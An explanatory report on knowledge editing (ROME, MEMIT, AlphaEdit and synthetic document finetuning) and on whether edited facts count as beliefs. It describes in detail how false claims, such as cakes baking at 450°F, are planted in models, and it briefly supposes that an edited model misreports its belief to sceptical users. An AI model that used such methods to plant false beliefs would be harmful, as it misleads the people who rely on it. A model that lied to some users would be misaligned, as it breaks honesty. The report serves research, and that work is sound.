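# Whether language models hold edited facts the way they hold trained beliefs

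## How a fact gets into a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a particular claim that a language model makes, after its main training is over. Engineers want to use it to correct outdated answers, and some researchers see control over a model's factual beliefs as a possible tool for AI safety. Two kinds of method change the model itself. Direct weight editing computes a small change to chosen numbers inside the model so that it gives a new answer about a subject. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on many machine-written documents that all treat the chosen claim as true.

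Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried both methods on the same false fact, that cakes bake at 450°F. The usual figure is 350°F, which a model trained on ordinary recipes gives. For the direct edit, they wrote the claim as a sentence about the best temperature for baking cakes, with its ending to be changed from 350F to 450F. For SDF, they described a world in which professional bakers use 450°F, generated 40,000 documents from that description and trained the model on them.

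Suppose both procedures work at least well enough that each model answers "450°F" when asked. Each model could have acquired a belief of the same kind as its old one about 350°F, a belief of some other kind, or only a habit of producing certain words after certain other words. The old answer was supported by evidence from a great deal of human baking, but it is not obvious what caused the new answer, what supports it now, or what would change it.

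In this report, a trained fact is a claim that a model makes because ordinary pretraining text supported it, and an edited fact is one it makes because someone deliberately changed its weights, by any method, to install it.

### Weights, predictions and beliefs

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "Preheat the oven to", a model trained on recipes gives a high probability to "350". To produce longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

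The weights are the function's adjustable numbers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early editing work, has 1.5 billion of them, and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the main model in the cake experiment, has about 70 billion. Both are open models well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The arithmetic of editing also applies to larger models of the same design, but the success rates may differ. Weights stay fixed while a user talks to the model. Activations are the temporary numbers the function computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

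Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict each next token in a huge body of text. At each position, the training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty of −log p, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. If the next token in a cake recipe is "350" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. The model learns the baking temperature through many such adjustments across many recipes, without anyone entering it in a table. Finetuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, more selective body of text, starting from the pretrained weights.

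One more piece of anatomy matters for editing. These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of activations, its hidden state h, and each layer l adds two vectors to it:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

The vector a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector m comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time.

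Philosophers mostly use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that most of them count it as a propositional attitude, a stance toward what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so to believe one is to believe the other. In the cake case, a model that completes one English sentence with "450°F" but still puts a German cake recipe at 180°C has learned a response to a sentence, and it would be odd to call that an attitude to a proposition.

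Philosophers disagree about what it is to believe something. On a representational account, a believer has a stored representation that plays the right role in reasoning and action. On a dispositional account, belief is an overall pattern of actual and possible behaviour, however the information is stored. Direct weight editing grew out of a search for where models store facts. Slocum and colleagues focus more on behaviour. Their measure, belief depth, is how closely a model's behaviour with an installed fact resembles its behaviour with a trained one.

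### Editing the weights directly

Direct editing treats a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The editor keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, so that the model gives the Space Needle's location as Paris.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set the pattern for later methods. To find where to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring a single activation from the clean one. If this brought back the right answer, the activation was presumably carrying the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one hidden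 state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Most of the effect at that position came through the MLPs. The researchers inferred that an MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector encoding a subject and outputs a vector carrying properties of that subject.

This suggests treating the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that pairs each key k with a value Wk. An edit then takes three steps.

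1. Find the key. The editor runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and averages. This average is k.
2. Find the target value. With the weights held fixed, an optimiser searches for a vector v that would make the model produce the new object if v took the place of the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle does not stop being a tower on its way to Paris.
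3. Change W so that k now gives v.

Many matrices would satisfy the last step. ROME picks the one that does least damage, in total squared error, to the pairs already stored. If K and V collect the old keys and values, and W was the best fit to them, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Requiring W′k = v adds one term, W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to find. Subtracting the old equation leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, with C = KKᵀ, and solving for Λ gives

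W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a scale factor that cancels out of the formula. Since nobody can list the keys a model has stored, Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

In the formula, the vector v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants for k and the value the layer currently gives. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs receive this correction, and the denominator scales it so that the output for k changes by exactly v − Wk, giving W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The output for any other key q shifts by the same difference multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, so the edit affects another input to the extent that its key overlaps with k.

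### A case in two dimensions

If a layer has two-dimensional keys and W and C are both the identity matrix, each key initially maps to itself. The editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to map to v = (0, 2). The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the update changes W to the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The new W maps three keys as follows.

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
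| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) |

The similar key has an overlap of 0.8 with the edited one, so it receives 0.8 of the correction, although no one asked for a change there. This spillover looks like sensible generalisation if the key stands for cupcakes but is a mistake if it stands for meringues, and the calculation is the same in both cases. A fact that ought to change, such as how much a bakery spends on energy, may have a key with no overlap, and then the edit does nothing to it in this layer.

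The matrix C lets ROME reduce the damage to some keys by accepting more damage to others. Suppose the sample text had contained the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the key (0.8, 0.6) nine times. The same formula would then move the common key (0.8, 0.6) only to about (0.61, 0.98), but it would move the rare key (0, 1), untouched before, to about (1.02, −1.04). The edit protects the keys that appear often in text, which may not be the ones logically independent of the edited fact.

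A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and the layers above it compute with its altered output, so an edit can change text that no one meant to change. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model also described him collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister and inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, an error it had made before the edit. Across 7,500 such false facts, the new object became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. Answers about neighbouring subjects were correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. These scores are good, but the test is mild because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one and need not be what the model would write.

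The edits also work in only one direction. The same researchers point out that changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit. That would be strange for someone who believes a proposition about the Space Needle and Seattle.

### Many edits at once

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it fails when used to make many edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. When they used ROME to add the facts one after another, the model gave only 21.0% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With their own method, MEMIT, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only to 26.6%.

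MEMIT changes two things. It stacks all the new keys into one matrix K₁ and all the gaps into another, R, and solves for them together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, and C₀ is an estimate of the old keys' covariance times a constant that sets how heavily the old associations count. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME imposes the new pair as an exact constraint, while MEMIT finds a least-squares compromise between new and old pairs. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's update would take the edited key only halfway, to (0.5, 1). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, so that each changes less. It edits them from lowest to highest, recomputing the activations after each step.

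*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports tests of MEMIT on GPT-J with facts added one at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated, though GPT-J lost far fewer earlier edits with MEMIT than with ROME.

AlphaEdit, the method in the cake experiment, goes at this problem through geometry. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys K₀ for facts they want to preserve, typically from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and work out the null space: the directions at right angles to every one of those keys. They then multiply the update by a matrix P that keeps only its part in those directions. Since PK₀ = 0,

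(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the preserved keys give exactly what they gave before. With the old facts safe, the objective no longer needs a term for them, and the optimiser can concentrate on the new ones plus any earlier edits.

In two dimensions this could fail completely. If both (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) were preserved keys, no direction would be left for an edit. The method relies on large layers having directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Completely unused directions are rare even there, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction in which the variation falls below a small cut-off, which makes the guarantee approximate. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the new facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring facts it scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model, so the guarantee for the sampled keys evidently does not cover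 everything near the edited subject.

Slocum and colleagues also found that some claims are hard to express as a triple. They wanted to install whole stories, so they broke each story into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite every claim as a subject, an old object and a new object. In one of the false stories, Kansas voters narrowly passed an abortion amendment in 2022, when in reality they rejected it. A sentence used to install the invented margin has to identify the amendment. But the activation at a phrase's last token also carries information about all the words before it, so the more context the sentence has, the less clearly the key represents the subject alone.

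### Training on invented documents

SDF also begins with a story, but keeps it in full. The editor writes what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, several paragraphs about a world where the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The one for cakes covers oven temperature, but its bakers also use frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. The researchers class this fact as "egregious", meaning that it plainly conflicts with basic knowledge. The detail in a universe context can settle questions that a one-line edit leaves open, such as whether the year would be a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

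A language model uses this description to propose types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For each type, it proposes specific documents and writes them in full. The drafts are then critiqued and revised. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and costs roughly $80 per fact with the model the researchers mostly used.

Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the fact in unrelated contexts. One model, trained on a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers therefore mix in 40,000 pages of ordinary web text. They also start each synthetic document with a fixed tag and exclude the tag from the training loss, so that the model learns to mention the fact mainly when the tag is present.

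Training uses the pretraining objective, next-token prediction. To save computation, the researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Their width, usually 64 here, is the correction's rank. Rank-one corrections did much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered strong results after ten. ROME's update also has rank one, though the comparison is loose because LoRA ordinarily adjusts many matrices and ROME adjusts one. A direct edit therefore seems to differ from a trained one more in how the procedure arrives at the numbers than in the form of the change to a matrix.

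A simpler way to get the answer "450°F" is to ask for it in a system prompt, which is text that precedes a conversation and instructs the model. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. A prompt changes the model's activations in that conversation but not its weights, so the model answers "350°F" again once the prompt is removed. By the definition above, a prompt does not create an edited fact, but it is a useful comparison because the old fact is certainly still in the weights.

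### What each process responds to

Cooks write 350°F in their recipes partly because cakes come out well at that temperature. If cakes needed 450°F, cooks would have written that instead, and the same training procedure would have produced different weights. The link between facts and weights is loose, because training uses only text. People copy from one another, and pretraining text contains many myths, which a model can absorb in the same way. Still, for many ordinary facts, a model makes the claim partly because it is true.

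ROME's formula does not depend on whether the new fact is true. The key comes from the subject's name, and the target value comes from a search for a vector that makes the model produce the string the editor typed. Wikipedia text enters through C, but only to protect other associations. The steps are the same whether the editor types 450F or 45F. The editor may have good reasons for choosing a fact, and Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 10,000 correct ones. In such a case the truth influences the answer through the editor, but the model receives the conclusion without any of the grounds for it.

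SDF falls between the two. It updates the weights on text by the same rule as pretraining, and the text includes reasons to believe the claim. In one sample, from a variant that trains on invented chats, the generated answer attributes a dark crust and even rising to baking at 450°F and cites a professional baking textbook. This has the form of evidence, but the documents exist because someone wanted the model to make the claim, and there would have been just as many, worded just as confidently, whatever temperature cakes need. Fabricated evidence can support a true claim as easily as a false one, and Slocum and colleagues used the same pipeline to install 20 true facts and 20 false ones. A prompt also gives the model testimony, but only for the length of a conversation.

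A direct edit and SDF differ in more than whether the model gets evidence, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to evidence alone. The direct edit works from short, isolated claims and computes its change with a formula. SDF uses 20 million tokens in which the claim recurs in thousands of settings, tied to reasons and consequences. If a model holds on to 450°F more firmly after SDF, the cause may be the invented evidence, the repetition, or the variety of settings. SDF is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining, because it starts from a model that has already learned 350°F and has to overcome it.

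## The view that there is no single belief to edit

Asking whether an edited model believes that cakes bake at 450°F assumes that the model can have beliefs about baking temperatures. A sceptic can reject that assumption. When people say that a cook believes cakes bake at 350°F, they mean that the belief is hers, that she is mistaken if it is false, that it is about cakes and ovens rather than one English sentence, and that she could lose it and keep most of her other beliefs. The sceptic therefore asks of any supposed belief of a language model whose it is, whether it aims at truth, which proposition it is a belief in, and whether it is a separate state or only one aspect of everything the model does.

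If these questions have no good answers, an edit changes what the model writes, and there is no further question about what it believes. But an argument that the model has no edited belief in 450°F may also imply that it had no trained belief in 350°F, in which case the argument gives no reason to treat the two differently.

### Whose belief is it?

Pretraining text comes from many authors who disagree with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, simulated this on a small scale. He invented an encyclopedia whose articles are lists of propositions, written in equal shares by three kinds of author: those who believe a set of propositions A, those who believe a different set B, and those who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small language model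 on them.

Of the articles the trained model wrote, 31% fitted an author who believes A, 33% fitted an author who believes B, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. The model contradicted itself between articles, much as the encyclopedia did, but it kept track of the kind of author within each one. A simple classifier reading the model's activations at the fifth token could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average activations of articles by believers in A, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

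Andreas thinks this model as a whole has no belief about a proposition that is in A and contradicts B. He says the same of real language models trained on authors with incompatible views, where beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". One of his examples uses a version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and a prompt in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect.

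Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a request to edit a fact usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, with no speaker or setting. If a model simulates different agents, it is therefore unclear which agent's belief the edit changes. They suggest that this may be one reason edits fail to carry over between contexts, because a different context may lead the model to write as a different persona, a speaker or character with its own opinions.

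This argument is fairly weak against the trained claim about 350°F. Nearly everyone who writes down an ordinary cake recipe gives a temperature near 350°F, so nearly every author a model might simulate shares the belief, and it is mostly harmless to call it the model's own. On a question that divides authors, such as whether a popular diet works, a trained model may have no answer of its own in this sense. The simulator argument is strongest for such contested claims, including those learned in training.

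Authors who hold one view tend to hold certain others, and a model has to learn which views go together to predict text well. In another of Andreas's examples, a text begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, and to continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe. Direct weight editing with ROME is different in that its formula contains nothing about an author. The new answer would therefore probably appear in the speech of almost any character, even one the story describes as always getting the oven temperature wrong. SDF attributes the claim to many invented writers, which is closer to how a model learns a widely shared fact in training.

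The miniature encyclopedia is also a limited guide to real models. Andreas notes that real models infer an author's state much less cleanly, and sometimes contradict themselves within a single document. Most models that people talk to have also had further training after pretraining that pushes them to answer as one fairly consistent assistant. If that training works, the assistant may be a single holder of beliefs after all.

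### Does it aim at truth?

Hase and colleagues set out the view that language models are like databases, which have no aim of their own to store only true or consistent information. If someone overwrote an entry in a recipe database so that it returned 450°F, nobody would say the database had changed its mind. People use a database as a tool, and if two entries conflict, the people who built it are responsible.

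*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with a dictionary, and another with animal tracks in snow. A person can learn about local wildlife from the tracks, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. A model could likewise carry information about cakes without believing any of it.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model's internal states represent the world, which many sceptics would deny, but argue that some representations are not beliefs. Someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake if she believes she is, but not if she only imagines it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, whereas pretraining shapes a model's internal states by how well they help to predict text. A model might predict its training text most efficiently with a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world, and nothing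 would be wrong with that picture by the standard of pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that have only been pretrained do not generally have beliefs.

Meng and colleagues developed ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are pretrained models without later training for truthfulness. If the argument is right, those models had no belief about the Space Needle before or after an edit, so neither the trained fact nor the edited one was held as a belief.

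The same researchers think later training can supply what is missing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model is trained on the ratings to predict what people will approve of, and its predictions guide further changes to the first model's weights. If the raters reward true answers, producing true answers becomes part of what the internal states are for, and the states can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues allow for other routes, such as connecting a model to a camera or pretraining it on text selected for its truth. Text that just happens to be mostly true is not enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

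They acknowledge the obvious objection that raters reward what they believe to be true. They reply that human perception may have the same problem, since it might connect people only to how the world appears. The reply seems fair, but it leaves open how much training for truthfulness is enough. Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how far current training gives models beliefs of their own rather than leaving them to imitate the people who wrote their pretraining text.

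The Llama model in the cake experiment had been through this kind of later training before it was edited, so the reply can apply to its belief in 350°F. Whether the reply also applies to 450°F depends on where the aim at truth comes from. Each state may get the aim from its own history. Training for truthfulness could have weakened the answer 350°F but did not, whereas the direct edit came later and involved no selection for truth. If so, the trained state is a belief and the edited one is not. Alternatively, the aim may belong to the model as a whole and cover any state that now functions as a belief.

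Hofweber and colleagues are closer to the second position. They call an edit an external modification of the model rather than a rational response by it. But they also hold that the model's beliefs, however it acquired them, ought to be coherent with one another after the edit, a requirement that does not apply to a database.

To say what coherence requires, they need a credence, or degree of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). The credence is then

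cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents to the 450°F claim with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2, and evades the question the rest of the time, its credence in the claim is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition does not require its credence in the opposite claim to be 0.25. An edited model might well have a credence of 0.6 in the claim that cakes do not bake best at 450°F.

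A standard argument from the philosopher James Joyce explains what would be wrong with having credences in a claim and its negation that add up to more than 1. It measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding the squares. If a model has a credence of 0.75 that cakes bake best at 450°F and 0.6 that they don't, the total is about 0.42 if the claim is true and 0.72 if it is false. With credences of 0.575 and 0.425, the totals are about 0.36 and 0.66. The second pair adds up to 1 and is more accurate whatever the right temperature is, so it is better for a model whose credences are meant to be accurate.

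An edited belief can be defective in this way, but a contradiction in an edited model is still hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues point out that such a model's later training favours coherence, while its pretraining favours fidelity to text that is full of contradictions. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to be coherent, or it may be accurately reproducing the contradictions in that text. The same is true of contradictions among trained facts, so an editor who finds a contradiction after an edit should first check whether it was there before.

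### Which proposition is it?

The credence formula takes a proposition p, but someone has to put p into words before a model can answer. If the model gives 0.9 to one wording and 0.2 to another, it is not clear which number measures its credence in p.

Editors face the same problem when they write the request. Hase and colleagues give the example of "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", from a dataset that researchers have used for editing. The claim doesn't specify whether someone with $20 or $1,000 left at the end of the month counts. When two people discuss it, their earlier conversation can settle what they mean, but an edit request is only a string. Even the claim about cakes could concern sponge cakes or fruit cakes, fan ovens or ordinary ones. SDF can resolve more of this ambiguity because the documents can spell out what the claim covers.

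Even when an edited claim is precise, the edit can fail to install a proposition, as the one-way edit to the Space Needle's location showed. A sceptic can say that the edit has only set the model's response to a form of words. But trained facts often work in only one direction too, so this is a weak objection to edited facts in particular.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 always appeared with the description first. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When a question gave the description and asked for the name, the largest GPT-3 model got 96.7% right for facts it had seen with the description first and none for facts it had seen with the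 name first. When a question gave the name and asked for the description, it got 50.0% right for facts it had seen with the name first and 0.1% for the others.

When given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better in reverse, and neither did models that had also seen other facts in both orders. A model such as GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A when its prompt contains "A is B", but training on a fact in one order did not teach it the fact in the other.

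The training objective makes this less surprising. A sentence with the name n first trains the model to give a high P(d | n), the probability of the description d after the name. The reversed question depends on P(n | d). In a coherent set of probabilities, Bayes' theorem ties these together:

P(n | d) = P(d | n) P(n) / P(d)

Suppose there are 30 equally likely people, and a description has probability 0.5 after the right name and 0.01 after each of the others. Someone who saw the description and reasoned from these numbers would give the right name a probability of 0.5 / 0.79, or about 0.63. A language model has no step that does this calculation. It computes the probability of the description given the name and the probability of the name given the description from different inputs, and the training sentence improves only the first.

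By the definitions used here, Berglund and colleagues' invented facts are edited facts, because finetuning put them in the model. Their evidence about ordinary trained facts is more tentative. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child instead. GPT-4 named the child in 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The likely explanation is that people rarely write about celebrities' parents with the parent first, though nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 trained on. Berglund and colleagues also cite a study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic text.

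Later work suggests that the problem depends on how a model trains. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text, compared with 0% for Llama, which learns to predict the next token. A modified finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, because most facts appear rarely. They propose training on every passage a second time with the words in reverse order but names intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

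None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model. A newer model might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son only because the reversal curse made the example famous, so a fair test would need facts that appear in only one order in the training text.

One-way knowledge therefore does not distinguish edited facts from trained ones, though it should be more common with direct edits than with popular trained facts. Popular facts appear in pretraining text in both orders, but a direct edit goes from subject to object even when the fact is as famous as the location of the Space Needle. The documents for SDF can include both orders. This would improve the model's answers, but a sceptic could still say that the model has two habits, one for each direction, and no attitude to a single proposition. The same objection would apply to a trained fact that works in both directions only because people wrote it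 both ways.

### Is it a separate state?

Philosophers raised this question about neural networks long before anyone edited a language model. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered what would follow if the human mind were a certain kind of neural network. They argued that everyday talk of belief assumes propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs have contents, cause actions and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one without changing the rest. In one of their examples, a woman who goes to her office wants to send some e-mail there and also wants to talk to her research assistant. Everyday psychology allows that only one of these desires made her go.

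To show how a network could lack a separate state for each belief, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a very small one to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". Both networks gave the right answers about dogs, but their weights differed throughout. Every weight in the first network helped to produce every answer, so no weight or group of weights was the belief that dogs have fur. The two networks also had no obvious feature in common that could count as that belief. They concluded that if human minds worked this way, there would be no such things as beliefs.

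Language models are much larger networks of broadly this kind. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a conceptual essay in ICLR Blogposts that reports no experiments, gives a recent version of the idea, in which a network "enacts" a fact through transformations that consistently lead to the right answer, rather than storing it. One could reply that Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network had only four hidden units, so its 16 propositions had to share them, whereas a model with billions of weights has room to keep facts apart. ROME's success seemed to support that reply, since Meng and colleagues had chosen where to edit by tracing where the model carried its facts.

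Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing had anything to do with the success. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing to measure how strongly the activations around that layer carried the fact. They also edited the fact at that layer with ROME and scored the edit by

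(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

Edits were not generally more successful in the layers where tracing found the fact. They should have been if a fact sits in a particular layer and an edit works by replacing it. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%.

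This may be partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second dataset, MEMIT and ordinary finetuning of selected layers. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where knowing a fact's location ought to help most. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They tested only short English prompts and fairly small models, and they warn that the results may not hold for larger ones.

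Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates in others. Trained facts may still have a location, and tracing may well be right about where GPT-J carries a fact as it processes a prompt. But a successful edit is poor evidence for propositional modularity, because it can succeed without changing the place where the old fact is stored.

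*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) found more structure in finetuned facts than Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network would suggest, though still no single location. The researchers finetuned four small models on mostly invented facts about films, such as which actors starred together. They then ran each model with a mixture of its old and new weights, switching between them as the model processed the sentence. If a model could name the second actor when only certain tokens used the new weights, those tokens were enough for it to retrieve the fact.

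They found two pathways. In one, which they call enrichment, the model adds the new information while it processes the first actor's name. In the other, called recall, it retrieves the information at the last token before the answer, even if the old weights processed the name. In some models and sentences, either pathway was enough for reasonable accuracy, and the two together nearly matched the fully finetuned model. With the new weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy fell to almost zero. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most probable next tokens, which is a generous measure. When they used real Wikipedia articles about 20 films, the overall pattern held, but each pathway was weaker by itself.

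A model could have a belief and retrieve it through two pathways, just as a person might remember an appointment and also have it in her diary. The harder problem for the view that models have discrete beliefs is that each finetuning run added about 1,000 film facts at once, and the grafts moved all of them together. Nief and colleagues found where in a sentence a model retrieves such facts, but not whether one fact could be removed without changing the others.

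A direct edit comes closest to passing this test. ROME's correction is a known matrix, which the editor can subtract from W to recover the original model. Nobody can identify such a matrix for the trained fact that cakes bake at 350°F. Edited facts are harder to separate when an editor adds many together. MEMIT solves for all of them at once, so each fact's contribution to the change depends on the keys of the others. Subtracting one contribution does not produce the model that the editor would have got by leaving that fact out. With SDF, the editor can remove the whole LoRA correction, but this removes the claims about frozen butter and olive oil along with the one about 450°F. Even ROME's matrix is only a correction, and it has no content apart from the model around it.

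The requirement that a belief be a separate state therefore counts at least as heavily against trained facts as against edited ones. It is more reasonable to conclude that being easy to remove is not what makes something a belief than that a model believes only what someone has inserted with ROME.

The same experiments do suggest a problem for edited facts. Hase and colleagues' idea of overriding implies that an edit may leave the old fact in place. ROME changes what the model does at the subject's name, which is where enrichment happens. If the trained fact also has a recall pathway, nothing in ROME's formula removes that pathway. A model that answers "450°F" might then still be able to produce both answers, giving the new one on the prompts that the editor tried. Finetuning can leave old material behind too, but it can change both pathways. Nief and colleagues found similar pathways when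 they shuffled the casts of real films so that the new facts conflicted with old ones.

### Answers that change with the prompt

Someone who gives up on finding a separate state for each belief can still expect a believer to answer a question in roughly the same way each time. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they think unstable answers are potentially the most serious threat to the claim that the models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question's phrasing can produce very different behaviour. A representation that guides the answer under one phrasing but not another may not have a steady enough role to be a belief.

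Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that each conversation creates a different agent with its own beliefs. This resembles Andreas's position, except that the agent is the model as it runs in that conversation rather than an author it imitates. Philosophers distinguish beliefs that a person has all the time from beliefs that are active in her thinking at a given moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights would hold the lasting kind and its activations the active kind. They also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. The weights do not change during a conversation, so on Helton's view a model might have only active beliefs. In that case neither pretraining nor an edit puts a belief into the weights. Each affects which beliefs will form when someone starts a conversation, and an edit succeeds to the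 extent that 450°F appears in the conversations where 350°F used to.

Their other reply is that the model does have stable beliefs and goals, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers are unstable because what it says can differ from what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues' credences would not help here, because they measure only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and the definition does not apply to a model that can lie.

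Instability affects trained facts too, but both replies work better for them than for edited facts. The trained answer about cakes is much the same in most conversations, and no one has deliberately installed a rival to it. An edited model has at least one known rival, the old answer, which may still be in the weights. Suppose such a model answers 450°F to most users and 350°F to one who sounds sceptical. On the first reply, the model has different beliefs in different conversations. On the second, it has one belief that it misreports to some users, and its answers alone don't show which users those are.

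## The view that a belief is whatever does a belief's work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo who becomes a tax lawyer in the United States. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that tax returns are normally due on April 15, because he talks, plans and reacts as someone with that belief would.

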